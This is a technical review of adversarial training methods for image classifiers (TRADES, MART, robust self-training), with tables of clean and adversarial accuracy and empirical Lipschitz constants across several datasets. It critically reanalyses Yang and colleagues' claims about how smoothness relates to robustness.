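β sets the price of a change in output relative to a mistake on a clean image. At zero, TRADES is ordinary training. As β grows without limit, any change in the output becomes too expensive, and a network that gives every image the same probabilities has no divergence at all. Zhang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with ten values of β and attacked it with 20 steps of PGD. Five of the results are:

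| β | 0.1 | 0.4 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy (%) | 91.31 | 87.91 | 87.01 | 83.82 | 81.72 |
| Adversarial accuracy (%) | 26.53 | 41.50 | 44.68 | 49.67 | 50.64 |

As β rises, each extra point of adversarial accuracy comes with a larger loss of clean accuracy. The loss is about a quarter of a point for β between 0.1 and 1, and about nine-tenths of a point between 1 and 5. On MNIST, raising β over the same range increased adversarial accuracy from 91.09% to 95.65% and lowered clean accuracy by only a quarter of a point in total.

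If classes lie more than 2ε apart, minimising the loss does not require this trade-off. A network that is confident and correct throughout the ε-ball around every example has near-zero cross-entropy and divergence, so it is close to optimal for any β. Yang and colleagues therefore attribute the drop in clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 to the training methods.

The best-known results come from a larger network, a Wide ResNet-34-10, at the same radius and against the same 20-step attack. With β at 1, it reached 88.64% clean and 49.14% adversarial accuracy, compared with 87.30% and 47.04% for Mądry and colleagues' network. Raising β to 6 lowered clean accuracy to 84.92% and raised adversarial accuracy to 56.61%. Extending the attack to 1,000 steps reduced adversarial accuracy only to 56.43%, but by December 2020 stronger attacks had reduced it to 52.92%, according to the leaderboard that Zhang and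 colleagues keep with their code. They recommend a β between 1 and 10. Many later experiments use 6, including those in *SORA* (2026), a paper on faster adversarial training.

### The direction of the divergence

The Kullback-Leibler divergence is not symmetric, so the order of the two outputs matters. Carmon and colleagues (2019) note in a footnote to *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* that the TRADES paper and its code use different orders. The paper puts the perturbed output in the place of the label, which gives KL(p(x′) ‖ p(x)), while the code puts the clean output there, which gives KL(p(x) ‖ p(x′)). Zhang and colleagues, who proposed TRADES, say that the two outputs can be swapped, and Carmon and colleagues follow the code.

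For small changes the two directions give nearly the same value. They differ when the output changes a lot. Suppose the network gives the correct one of two classes a probability of 0.99 on the clean image and 0.50 on the perturbed one. The table shows the divergence and the size of its gradient with respect to each margin:

| | Code: KL(clean ‖ perturbed) | Paper: KL(perturbed ‖ clean) |
|---|---|---|
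| Divergence | 0.64 | 1.61 |
| Pull on the perturbed margin | 0.49 | 1.15 |
| Pull on the clean margin | 0.05 | 0.49 |

In the code's direction, the pull on the perturbed output is about eleven times as strong as the pull on the clean output, so a confident clean output acts almost like a fixed target. In the paper's direction the ratio is only 2.3, and training pulls the clean output much harder towards the uncertain perturbed output. The code's version should probably preserve clean accuracy better at the same β, but this calculation covers a single image and doesn't compare trained networks.

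*Decoupled Kullback-Leibler Divergence Loss* (Cui, Tian and colleagues, 2023) explains the imbalance in general. With the divergence taken in the direction the code uses, the perturbed scores receive the gradient of an ordinary cross-entropy loss whose labels are the clean probabilities. The gradient on the clean scores comes from a squared error, which compares the difference between each pair of class scores before and after the perturbation and weights each pair by the product of the two classes' clean probabilities. If the network is confident, at least one probability in every pair is close to zero, so the weights are small and the clean scores hardly move.

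### Later changes to the loss

TRADES applies the same β to every image, including those the network misclassifies. This comes from step 3 of the bound, because the boundary error counts only correctly classified inputs while the divergence term covers all inputs. A tighter bound would drop the penalty on misclassified images. Wang, Zou and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness Requires Revisiting Misclassified Examples*, tested whether the distinction matters, using the 13% of CIFAR-10 training images that an adversarially trained network misclassified. Robustness fell sharply when they retrained the network without perturbing those images, but changed little when they instead left an equal number of correctly classified images unperturbed. Adding a divergence term to adversarial training also helped more on the misclassified images than on the others.

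Their method, MART, therefore gives the penalty more weight where the network is unsure of the correct class:

BCE(p(x′), y) + λ · KL( p(x) ‖ p(x′) ) · (1 − p_y(x))

Here p_y(x) is the probability of the correct class on the clean image, and λ has the same role as β. An image with a probability of 0.2 gets 16 times the weight of one with 0.95. BCE is cross-entropy plus a term that grows with the probability of the strongest wrong class. Unlike TRADES, MART applies the label to the perturbed image, so when the model misclassifies the clean image, MART does more than hold the perturbed output close to the wrong answer. MART's attack also raises the loss against the label, as in adversarial training.

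Wang and colleagues compared the methods on a Wide ResNet-34-10 under 20-step PGD at 8/255, with both the most robust checkpoint and the last one:

| | Clean accuracy (%) | Adversarial, best checkpoint (%) | Adversarial, last checkpoint (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 87.30 | 52.68 | 49.31 |
| TRADES | 84.22 | 56.40 | 53.16 |
| MART | 84.17 | 58.56 | 57.39 |

MART beats TRADES by 2.2 points at the best checkpoint and 4.2 at the last, with about the same clean accuracy. TRADES leads adversarial training by less than 4 points here, compared with 9.6 in the original paper. The smaller lead is partly due to when training stopped.

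Cui and colleagues changed the divergence itself. They mainly objected that the weights in the squared error come from the network's prediction for a single image, so a wrong prediction puts the largest weights on the wrong class. Their Improved KL loss takes the weights from the network's average prediction for all images of the true class, and it lets the squared error act on the perturbed scores as well as the clean ones. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the two changes raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 30.29% to 31.91% and clean accuracy from 62.87% to 65.76%. Nearly all the gain came from the class averages.

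On CIFAR-10, a Wide ResNet-34-10 trained with this loss and basic image augmentation reached 57.09% accuracy under AutoAttack. A Wide ResNet-28-10 trained with the loss and 20 million generated images reached 67.75%. An earlier method had reached 67.31% with the same network and number of generated images, so the choice of divergence made little difference once data was plentiful. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still uses the loss to fine-tune robust networks.

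More recent papers address other weaknesses by changing the loss or the attack. *D2R* (2025) combines the divergence, which responds to small changes in probability, with a squared error that measures the overall deviation, and takes its target outputs from a separate guide network. *RegMix* (2025) includes the divergence in both directions, so that the loss doesn't depend on the direction chosen, and reports better robustness against both standard and stronger attacks. *Structured Confidence Perturbation via Fisher Geometry for Adversarial Training* (2026) uses an attack that raises the sum of the cross-entropy and the divergence. The cross-entropy pushes the image towards a wrong answer, while the divergence disturbs the whole list of probabilities, which is meant to rule out attacks that leave the order of the classes unchanged.

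None of these variants has settled whether to use TRADES or plain adversarial training. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025), which studies fine-tuning pre-trained networks for robustness, finds no consensus on which loss to use.

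## What is robust self-training, and which version has been compared with the others?

Robust self-training changes the data a network trains on and can use either the adversarial training loss or the TRADES loss. An ordinary network already classifies clean images well, so it can label more images without human help. Robustness mostly requires the output to stay the same when an image changes slightly, which a network can learn without knowing the right answer. Carmon and colleagues therefore added a large set of unlabelled images to robust training. Yang and colleagues left the unlabelled images out of their comparison, so their results for "robust self-training" come from a substantially different method.

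### The three steps

The algorithm of Carmon and colleagues needs a labelled set, an unlabelled set, a robust loss and a weight w.

1. Train an ordinary network on the labelled images.
2. Label the unlabelled images with this network. Its answers are called pseudo-labels.
3. Train the final network on both sets by minimising

Σᵢ robust loss(xᵢ, yᵢ) + w · Σⱼ robust loss(uⱼ, ŷⱼ)

Here xᵢ and yᵢ are the labelled images and their labels, and uⱼ and ŷⱼ are the unlabelled images and their pseudo-labels. Step 1 uses ordinary training because the first network only has to label unaltered images, and robust training would make it less accurate on them.

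With w below 1, each labelled image counts for more than each unlabelled one. This makes sense if the pseudo-labels contain errors or the unlabelled images differ from the labelled ones. A lower w also offsets the larger number of unlabelled images. For CIFAR-10, Carmon and colleagues added 500,000 unlabelled images to the 50,000 labelled ones, so the second sum has ten times as many terms as the first.

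The unlabelled images came from 80 Million Tiny Images, the collection from which CIFAR-10 was drawn. Most of that collection falls outside the ten CIFAR-10 classes, so Carmon and colleagues trained a separate classifier with an eleventh class for everything else. They used its scores to pick 50,000 images for each of the ten classes, leaving out any image close to one in the test set. The extra images needed no new labels for the ten classes, but this selection made them very different from a random sample of the collection.

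The first network was about 96% accurate on clean test images, so it would mislabel roughly one in 25 of the extra images if they were as easy as the test images. The effect of a wrong pseudo-label depends on the robust loss. Carmon and colleagues used the TRADES loss, whose divergence term still trains the network to keep its output stable around a mislabelled image. With the adversarial training loss, the whole loss for that image is computed against the wrong label.

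The robust loss in step 3 is essential. When Carmon and colleagues trained the final network on the same images with the ordinary loss, its accuracy was 96.4% on clean images and 0% under attack. They also tried a version that replaces the worst-case perturbation with large random noise. At test time, this version returns the class the network predicts most often under such noise, which makes it possible to certify robustness to changes limited in straight-line distance.

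### Fixed and moving targets

Uesato, Alayrac and colleagues (2019) independently developed nearly the same method, which they called unsupervised adversarial training, in *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* One version, with "fixed targets", uses an ordinary network to label the extra images and then applies the adversarial training loss to them. Uesato and colleagues consider this version nearly equivalent to the method of Carmon and colleagues, apart from the choice of loss.

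The "online targets" version needs no separate network for the unlabelled images. It uses the current network's output on each clean image as the target and penalises the divergence between that target and the output on the perturbed image. This is the divergence term of TRADES, except that the gradient passes only through the output on the perturbed image, so the penalty cannot pull the clean output towards the perturbed one.

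Uesato and colleagues used Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network to explain why labels should matter so little. The network's natural error is only about 13%, while its boundary error is at least 41%, and training can reduce boundary error with unlabelled images.

### The general estimator

Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, wrote robust self-training as a weighted sum of four losses:

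a · clean loss on labelled images
+ b · adversarial loss on labelled images
+ c · clean loss on unlabelled images
+ d · adversarial loss on unlabelled images

The two losses on unlabelled images use the ordinary network's predictions as targets. The TRADES version of this scheme replaces the adversarial losses with the TRADES divergence term.

The term weighted by c keeps the robust network close to the ordinary one, as measured by their predictions on unlabelled images. In linear regression, where a prediction is a weighted sum of the inputs, the average squared difference between two models' predictions is

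(θ_ord − θ)ᵀ Σ (θ_ord − θ)

where θ_ord and θ are the weights of the ordinary and the robust model, and Σ records how much the inputs vary in each direction. Suppose the inputs have a mean of zero and vary independently in two directions, with a variance of 100 in one and 1 in the other. If the two models' weights differ by 0.1 in the first direction, the penalty is 1. The same difference in the second direction costs only 0.01. The penalty is therefore largest where a difference would change predictions most on typical inputs, and unlabelled data is enough to estimate Σ. For linear regression without noise, Raghunathan and colleagues proved that a version of this estimator never has a higher clean error than the ordinary model.

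The term weighted by d penalises unstable predictions on the unlabelled images. Both unlabelled terms seem to be necessary in practice. With only the clean loss on these images, a CIFAR-10 network had 0.3% accuracy under attack. A method whose only loss on these images was a penalty for unstable predictions reached 56.5% under attack, about one percentage point more than TRADES without the extra images, but its clean accuracy was slightly lower (83.2% against 84.0%).

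Raghunathan and colleagues also ran robust self-training with each of the two robust losses, using the same 500,000 unlabelled images and the same architecture. At a radius of 8/255, under a 20-step attack, the results were:

| Robust loss | Clean accuracy (%) | Adversarial accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 91.8 | 58.5 |
| TRADES | 89.7 | 63.1 |

Both networks had higher clean and adversarial accuracy than networks trained with the same loss on labelled images alone. The network trained with TRADES had 4.6 points higher adversarial accuracy than the other, but 2.1 points lower clean accuracy.

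### What Yang and colleagues tested

Yang and colleagues trained on labelled images only, with the loss

loss(x, y) + λ · max over x′ of loss(x′, y)

They write the weight as λ in their tables and as β in their appendix, where it is unrelated to the β in TRADES. They credit robust self-training to the 2020 paper by Raghunathan and colleagues and describe it as minimising a combination of clean and robust losses. Those losses are the first two terms of the general estimator, and setting c and d to zero leaves this label-only loss, up to a constant factor.

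They omitted the unlabelled data to keep the comparison fair. If one method had received half a million extra images, its results would have reflected the data as well as the loss. But without the unlabelled data, the method no longer involves self-training, because no network labels anything. Using pseudo-labels on the training images would not have changed this, because the ordinary CIFAR-10 network in their comparison classifies every training image correctly, so its pseudo-labels would match the existing labels.

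Yang and colleagues could have kept the comparison fair by giving the same pseudo-labelled images to every method, much as Raghunathan and colleagues did with two losses. They would then have compared all the methods with and without those images, instead of treating robust self-training as one more method. They write that robust self-training does not completely close the gap between robustness and accuracy, "particularly when using only labeled data". Their main tables support this for the label-only loss but provide no evidence about training with unlabelled images.

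Minimising the label-only loss is ordinary training at λ = 0 and approaches adversarial training as λ grows. Dividing the loss by 1 + λ gives the adversarial loss a weight of λ/(1 + λ) without changing which network minimises the total. By the first-order argument, training on this mixture amounts to ordinary training plus a gradient penalty of weight ε·λ/(1 + λ), compared with ε for adversarial training.

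One would therefore expect the results to move steadily from those of ordinary training to those of adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, they do:

| | Ordinary training | λ = 0.5 | λ = 1 | λ = 2 | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial share of the loss (%) | 0 | 33 | 50 | 67 | 100 |
| Clean accuracy (%) | 93.81 | 85.11 | 84.61 | 83.87 | 83.51 |
| Accuracy under PGD-10 (%) | 0.00 | 39.58 | 40.89 | 41.75 | 43.51 |

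Most of the change occurs by λ = 0.5, where a third of the loss is adversarial. Beyond that, clean accuracy falls by only 1.6 points and adversarial accuracy rises by 3.9. These differences may not come entirely from the loss. The comparison is fair in its data, but Yang and colleagues started the label-only networks at a learning rate of 0.001 and the other CIFAR-10 networks at 0.01. They also report only one run of each experiment.

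### Three losses on the same two networks

A small example shows how the losses differ. Suppose that, for an image in a two-class problem, two networks give the true class these probabilities:

| | Clean image | Worst perturbed image |
|---|---|---|
| Network A | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Network B | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Both networks classify the image correctly with and without the attack, so they are equally accurate on it. B is smoother, because its output stays the same under the perturbation, while the margin between A's two scores falls from 2.20 to 0.41.

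The loss on a true-class probability of 0.9 is 0.105, and on 0.6 it is 0.511. For A, the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the clean and the perturbed output is 0.226, taken in the direction that the TRADES code uses. For B it is zero. The losses are then:

| | Network A | Network B | Lower loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 0.511 | 0.511 | Equal |
| Label-only, λ = 1 | 0.616 | 1.022 | A |
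| TRADES, β = 1 | 0.332 | 0.511 | A |
| TRADES, β = 3 | 0.784 | 0.511 | B |
| TRADES, β = 6 | 1.463 | 0.511 | B |

As in the earlier two-class example, the adversarial training loss is the same for both networks. The label-only loss adds a term that falls as confidence on the clean image rises, so it is lower for A, the less smooth network. The difference is 0.405 at every λ, because λ scales only the adversarial part, which is the same for both.

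The TRADES loss is 0.105 + 0.226β for A and 0.511 for B, so B has the lower loss once β exceeds about 1.8. (The threshold is about 1.3 with the divergence in the direction printed in the TRADES paper.) Yang and colleagues tested β = 1, 3 and 6. A has the lower loss at 1, and B has the lower loss at 3 and 6.

All three losses would be lower for a network that gave the true class a probability of 0.9 on both images. Its loss would be 0.105 under adversarial training and under TRADES with any β, and 0.211 under the label-only loss with λ = 1. The losses favour different networks only when training cannot make the network both confident and stable around an image. In that case, TRADES with a large β favours a network that is more stable but less confident.

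Adding unlabelled images does not change these preferences. For an unlabelled image with a correct pseudo-label, Carmon and colleagues' method gives the same values as the TRADES rows above. On the same image, Uesato and colleagues' fixed-target loss is 0.511 for both networks, as in adversarial training. Their online-target loss is 0.226 for A and zero for B, so on unlabelled images it is always lower for the more stable network.

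## Which method produces the smoothest networks?

TRADES with β = 6 produced the smoothest network in every comparison that Yang and colleagues ran. In their summary, they say that adversarial training, TRADES and label-only robust self-training produce much smoother networks than ordinary training, gradient regularisation and local linearity regularisation, and that TRADES is the smoothest overall. Their figures contain several exceptions to this summary, and the design of the experiments makes many of the smaller differences hard to interpret.

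### The experiments

The comparison covers MNIST, CIFAR-10, Restricted ImageNet and SVHN, a collection of digits photographed on house fronts.

| | MNIST | SVHN | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training images | 60,000 | 73,257 | 50,000 | 257,748 |
| Test images | 10,000 | 26,032 | 10,000 | 10,150 |
| Classes | 10 | 10 | 10 | 9 |
| Network | CNN1, CNN2 | Wide ResNet-40-10 | Wide ResNet-40-10 | ResNet-50 |
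| Perturbation radius | 0.1 | 0.031 | 0.031 | 0.005 |
| Epochs | 160 | 60 | 120 | 70 |

CNN1 is a small network with two convolutional and two fully connected layers, and CNN2 has four convolutional and three fully connected layers. The Restricted ImageNet photographs were 64 × 64 pixels after cropping. Yang and colleagues ran their ten-step smoothness search on the test images for each trained network.

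Every result comes from a single run, so the tables give little idea of how much a constant would change with different random starting weights.

Once a network classifies nearly all its training images correctly, it can keep lowering the cross-entropy by enlarging its scores, which also enlarges its Lipschitz constant. Weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, limits this growth, but none of the networks used it. The ordinary CIFAR-10 network reached 100% training accuracy, so its Lipschitz constant probably depends on how long it trained as well as on the loss.

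Learning rates also differed between methods. On CIFAR-10, label-only robust self-training started at a lower rate than the other methods. On SVHN, adversarial training, label-only robust self-training and local linearity regularisation started at 0.001, and the others, including TRADES, at 0.01. A network trained at a lower learning rate for the same number of epochs may end up with smaller scores, whichever loss it is trained with.

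The comparison was also uneven, because TRADES and label-only robust self-training each appear at three strengths, while gradient regularisation and local linearity regularisation appear at only one. Yang and colleagues did not tune any method to perform at its best, and a heavier gradient penalty might well have given a smoother network. Their version of local linearity regularisation was also much less robust than Qin and colleagues' original, so its smoothness may not be typical of the method.

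### The measured constants

These are the empirical Lipschitz constants on test images. Lower is smoother.

| | MNIST, CNN1 | MNIST, CNN2 | SVHN | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 67.25 | 23.06 | 149.82 | 425.71 | 32,228.51 |
| Local linearity regularisation | 30.44 | 9.75 | 61.64 | 94.68 | 4,795.66 |
| Gradient regularisation | 26.05 | 20.26 | 40.83 | 28.53 | 886.75 |
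| Adversarial training | 8.84 | 6.09 | 13.03 or 16.51 | 26.23 | 287.97 |
| Label-only, λ = 0.5 | 11.09 | 8.27 | 19.56 | 20.67 | 451.57 |
| Label-only, λ = 1 | 11.31 | 6.26 | 23.19 | 23.15 | 355.43 |
| Label-only, λ = 2 | 12.39 | 4.55 | 23.18 | 23.80 | 394.40 |
| TRADES, β = 1 | 9.69 | 4.74 | 18.75 | 28.01 | 2,144.66 |
| TRADES, β = 3 | 7.83 | 2.14 | 10.15 | 22.42 | 396.67 |
| TRADES, β = 6 | 2.87 | 1.36 | 5.20 | 13.05 | 200.90 |

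The figures in different columns are not directly comparable, because the radius differs. A network that only has to withstand changes of 0.005 can afford much steeper scores than one that has to withstand 0.1. Multiplying each constant by its radius corrects for this. The product is the total change in all the scores if the steepest slope continued to the edge of the ball:

| | MNIST, CNN1 | MNIST, CNN2 | SVHN | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
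|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 6.7 | 2.3 | 4.6 | 13.2 | 161 |
| Adversarial training | 0.88 | 0.61 | 0.40 or 0.51 | 0.81 | 1.44 |
| TRADES, β = 6 | 0.29 | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.40 | 1.00 |

For adversarial training, the raw constants vary by a factor of 47 across datasets, but the products vary by a factor of less than 4, so most of the variation in the constants reflects the radius. The ordinary networks were trained without a radius, and their products still range from 2.3 to 161.

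Smoothness also depends on the network. On MNIST, replacing CNN1 with CNN2 cut the constant for ordinary training from 67.25 to 23.06, which is lower than gradient regularisation achieved with CNN1. The change also reversed the ranking of the two regularisation methods. Gradient regularisation was slightly smoother with CNN1, but local linearity regularisation was about twice as smooth with CNN2.

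### Exceptions to the summary

In every column, ordinary training gives the roughest network, and TRADES networks become smoother as β rises from 1 to 3 to 6. If β had no effect, the three TRADES constants would fall in this order by chance in one column out of six, and in all five columns about once in 7,800 tries. This makes the effect of β the best-supported result in the comparison, despite the single runs. Raising β from 1 to 6 roughly halved the constant on CIFAR-10 and lowered clean accuracy by half a point. On Restricted ImageNet, it cut the constant by a factor of more than ten and lowered clean accuracy by 3.4 points.

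At β = 1, however, TRADES was smoother than adversarial training only with CNN2. On CIFAR-10 it was slightly rougher, and on Restricted ImageNet its constant was more than seven times as high (2,144.66 against 287.97). It was still rougher on Restricted ImageNet at β = 3. In the two-network example, too, the less smooth network had the lower TRADES loss at β = 1.

The TRADES penalty may also miss some of this roughness because it acts on probabilities, which can barely change when the network is confident, even if its scores change steeply. Luo and colleagues prove that softmax, the function that turns scores into probabilities, has a Lipschitz constant of exactly ½ for straight-line distance, where some earlier work had given 1. The probabilities therefore move at most half as far as the scores, even at low confidence.

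Gradient regularisation does not fit the proposed grouping on CIFAR-10. Its constant of 28.53 is about 9% above adversarial training's and 2% above that of TRADES with β = 1, while ordinary training is 15 times as rough as gradient regularisation. In the other four columns, gradient regularisation is between 2.5 and 3.3 times as rough as adversarial training, though on Restricted ImageNet it is more than twice as smooth as TRADES with β = 1. The two groups are also close with CNN2, where local linearity regularisation reached 9.75 and label-only robust self-training with λ = 0.5 reached 8.27.

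Label-only robust self-training appears to produce smoother networks than adversarial training on CIFAR-10, at all three values of λ. CIFAR-10 is the only dataset where this happens, and the only one for which Yang and colleagues report different learning rates for the two methods. On SVHN, where both methods started with a learning rate of 0.001, adversarial training produced clearly smoother networks. The CIFAR-10 result may therefore come from the difference in learning rates rather than the difference in losses.

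A higher λ also does not reliably make the network smoother, although it gives the adversarial loss more weight. As λ increases, the constant rises on CIFAR-10 and for CNN1, falls for CNN2, and shows no consistent trend on the other two datasets. Under the first-order argument, the constant should fall steadily, but this is not guaranteed.

### How much would another run change?

For adversarial training on SVHN, the appendix gives a constant of 13.03, while the main paper gives 16.51, 27% higher. The two figures must belong to different networks, because the clean test accuracies also differ (92.45% and 91.68%). Yang and colleagues do not explain the discrepancy, so the networks may differ in their settings as well as their random starts.

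The search seems to add little noise. The appendix repeats the smoothness measurement for the three label-only CIFAR-10 networks, whose clean accuracies are the same in both places. The two sets of constants differ by at most 1%: 20.67 and 20.61 for λ = 0.5, 23.15 and 22.92 for λ = 1, and 23.80 and 23.95 for λ = 2. If these are the same networks measured twice, nearly all of the 27% difference on SVHN comes from training.

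A second pair of figures suggests less variation. For label-only robust self-training with λ = 0.5 on Restricted ImageNet, the constant is 451.57 in the main paper and 439.77 in the appendix, a difference of less than 3%. The clean test accuracies again differ, but only slightly (92.02% and 92.13%).

Two pairs are too few for a reliable error margin, so it is safer to use the larger difference, 27%. On CIFAR-10, that is as large as the gap between adversarial training (26.23) and the smoothest label-only network (20.67). It would also cover the gap between adversarial training and TRADES with β = 1 or β = 3. These networks and the gradient-regularised one are best treated as tied. Only TRADES with β = 6 is clearly smoother, with half the constant of adversarial training. Its constant is smaller than that of adversarial training by a factor of at least 2.5 on SVHN and at least 3 on MNIST.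 The gap is smallest on Restricted ImageNet, where adversarial training's constant is 43% higher.

### Smoother, or just smaller scores?

Even this result is hard to interpret, because the constant depends on the size of a network's scores. Doubling every score of the CIFAR-10 network trained with β = 6 would raise its constant from 13.05 to 26.10, almost the same as for adversarial training, without changing its answer for any image. A fair comparison would divide each constant by the network's typical margin, but Yang and colleagues do not report margins.

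There is reason to think the correction would matter. A high β can favour a network that is stable but less confident. More generally, *RobustBench* (2020), a public benchmark with a library of robust networks, found that most networks trained to resist per-pixel attacks on CIFAR-10 are underconfident, meaning they are right more often than their probabilities imply. The average mismatch between confidence and accuracy was 21 percentage points, compared with 4 for an ordinary network. The usual correction divides the scores by a constant called the temperature, and for most of the robust networks the best temperature was below one. Their scores were too small, and dividing by a number below one would enlarge them and so raise the networks' Lipschitz constants.

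Margins also differ between robust methods. Kanai, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2022), in *One-vs-the-Rest Loss to Focus on Important Samples in Adversarial Training*, gave each class its own Lipschitz constant and proved that an image is safe if its margin is at least ε times the sum of the correct class's constant and the largest constant of any class. They also plotted the margins of attacked CIFAR-10 training images for several methods on the same kind of network. Adversarial training produced two peaks, one for easy images and one for hard ones, while the margins bunched around zero with MART and similar methods, which concentrate on images near the decision boundary. Ranking methods by Lipschitz constant alone therefore ignores that two networks with equal constants could be very differently protected.

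Score size is less likely to explain the much larger gap in smoothness between ordinary and adversarial training. For score size alone to explain the gap on CIFAR-10, the robust network's scores would have to be about 16 times smaller than the ordinary network's.

### Later measurements

*RobustBench* later measured smoothness at both intermediate layers and the output, and also found that, for a fixed architecture, robust training gives significantly smoother classifiers than ordinary training. The fixed architecture matters, given the difference between the two MNIST networks.

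*Adversarial Feature Alignment* (2024) measured local Lipschitz constants with a similar gradient search, using 20 steps at a radius of 8/255 and ten repetitions:

| | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.0319 | 0.2687 |
| Contrastive training without attacks | 0.2069 | 0.4878 |
| Adversarial training | 0.0089 | 0.0493 |
| AdvCL | 0.0054 | 0.0263 |
| Adversarial feature alignment | 0.0036 | 0.0623 |

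Contrastive training teaches a network to place related images close together in its internal representation. AdvCL does this with attacked images and then fine-tunes the network with TRADES at β = 6. Adversarial feature alignment, the paper's own method, uses both attacked images and their class labels.

The constants are thousands of times smaller than those of Yang and colleagues, and the paper does not specify the norm, so only the ratios are useful. Adversarially trained networks were 3.6 times as smooth as ordinarily trained ones on CIFAR-10 and 5.5 times as smooth on CIFAR-100. In the 2020 comparison they were also smoother, but by a much larger factor of 16. The paper also presents its figures as upper limits for all images, but a gradient search can only find values at or below the true maximum.

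AdvCL is the closest thing to a test of the order within the robust group. Its constant was 39% lower than adversarial training's on CIFAR-10 and 47% lower on CIFAR-100, which would fit a smoothing effect of TRADES at high β. But the contrastive pre-training could have caused the difference, and the table has no row for TRADES alone. The order can also change with the dataset, as the paper's own method was the smoothest on CIFAR-10 but rougher than adversarial training on CIFAR-100.

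Searches like these can miss the steepest place in the ball. *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (2025) instead computed certified upper bounds, which the true maximum steepness cannot exceed, for two MNIST networks, one trained ordinarily and the other with a penalty on the gradients of its scores. The penalised network had the lower bound at every radius tested, from 1/256 to 1/2. A bound can be looser for one network than for another, so this does not prove that the penalised network is smoother, but it is consistent with the search results. The experiment did not include adversarial training or TRADES.

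A network can also be trained towards a specific degree of smoothness. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026) adds a penalty when the ratio of output distance to input distance for two neighbouring inputs exceeds a chosen limit. With the limit set at 0.032, the average ratio was 0.028 on MNIST but 0.081 on CIFAR-10, where 95% of the sampled pairs exceeded the limit. These are averages over random neighbours, so the ratio is presumably higher in the worst directions. Computing the exact maximum, the Lipschitz constant, is NP-hard even for a two-layer network. With a penalty 100 times as heavy, the networks lost 46 points of clean accuracy on Imagenette (a small subset of ImageNet) and 11 points on CIFAR-10, but only 0.4 points on MNIST.

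*Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) tracked the loss over 20 steps of PGD for an ordinary network and two adversarially trained ones, with training radii of 0.1 and 0.2. The loss rose quickly for the ordinary network and slowly for the other two. The final average losses of the two adversarially trained networks differed by only 0.052, but their accuracies under attack at a radius of 0.2 differed by nearly 60 points.

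## Are smoother networks harder to attack?

Smoother networks are clearly harder to attack when comparing groups of training methods, but smoothness predicts little within the robust group. Yang and colleagues wrote that local smoothness "appears mostly correlated with adversarial accuracy", and that the more robust methods produce the smoothest networks. An earlier draft of their paper also linked a small Lipschitz constant to high clean accuracy, but their tables contradict that across methods. On CIFAR-10, the two roughest networks, from ordinary training and local linearity regularisation, have the highest clean accuracy (93.81% and 91.44%). On Restricted ImageNet, the three roughest networks are the three most accurate on clean images.

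### The accuracies under attack

These are the networks' adversarial accuracies on test images, in per cent. The SVHN column uses the multi-targeted attack, which is stronger than the PGD-10 attack used in the other columns.

| | MNIST, CNN1 | MNIST, CNN2 | SVHN | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 59.83 | 86.01 | 1.06 | 0.00 | 7.89 |
| Local linearity regularisation | 92.14 | 95.13 | 20.95 | 22.05 | 52.62 |
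| Gradient regularisation | 91.03 | 93.71 | 14.59 | 21.32 | 62.14 |
| Adversarial training | 97.21 | 98.03 | 49.47 | 43.51 | 82.25 |
| Label-only, λ = 0.5 | 96.53 | 97.72 | 45.98 | 39.58 | 79.24 |
| Label-only, λ = 1 | 96.96 | 98.27 | 47.06 | 40.89 | 79.69 |
| Label-only, λ = 2 | 97.09 | 98.48 | 47.58 | 41.75 | 81.41 |
| TRADES, β = 1 | 96.60 | 98.10 | 46.40 | 43.66 | 79.90 |
| TRADES, β = 3 | 96.66 | 98.54 | 49.41 | 46.63 | 82.28 |
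| TRADES, β = 6 | 93.68 | 98.73 | 52.82 | 48.58 | 82.13 |

In every column, all seven networks in the lower part of the table beat all three in the upper part. Rank correlation measures how closely the networks' order by smoothness matches their order by robustness. It is 1 if the two orders are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

| | All ten networks | The seven robust ones |
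|---|---|---|
| MNIST, CNN1 | 0.50 | −0.43 |
| MNIST, CNN2 | 0.96 | 0.89 |
| SVHN | 0.88 | 0.68 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.68 | 0.11 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.76 | 0.39 |

The correlation across all ten networks is always positive, but much of it comes from the difference between the three weaker methods and the other seven. On CIFAR-10, it almost disappears when the three weaker methods are removed. With seven networks, a correlation of at least 0.68 in either direction would occur by chance about one time in ten. Only the larger MNIST network provides good evidence that, among robust networks, the smoother ones are harder to attack.

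### The rows that do not fit

On CIFAR-10, the networks trained with gradient regularisation and TRADES (β = 1) are almost equally smooth, with constants of 28.53 and 28.01. Under PGD-10, however, gradient regularisation keeps 21.32% accuracy and TRADES keeps 43.66%. Label-only robust self-training with λ = 0.5 produces the second-smoothest of the seven networks on that dataset, but also the least robust.

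On Restricted ImageNet, one network is both rougher and more robust than another. TRADES with β = 1 is more than twice as rough as gradient regularisation (2,144.66 against 886.75), yet it withstands the attack on 79.90% of images, compared with 62.14% for gradient regularisation. It is also more than ten times as rough as TRADES with β = 6, but its accuracy under attack is only 2.2 percentage points lower.

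On the small MNIST network, TRADES with β = 6 has by far the lowest constant, 2.87. Adversarial training has a constant of 8.84, but its adversarial accuracy is 3.5 points higher.

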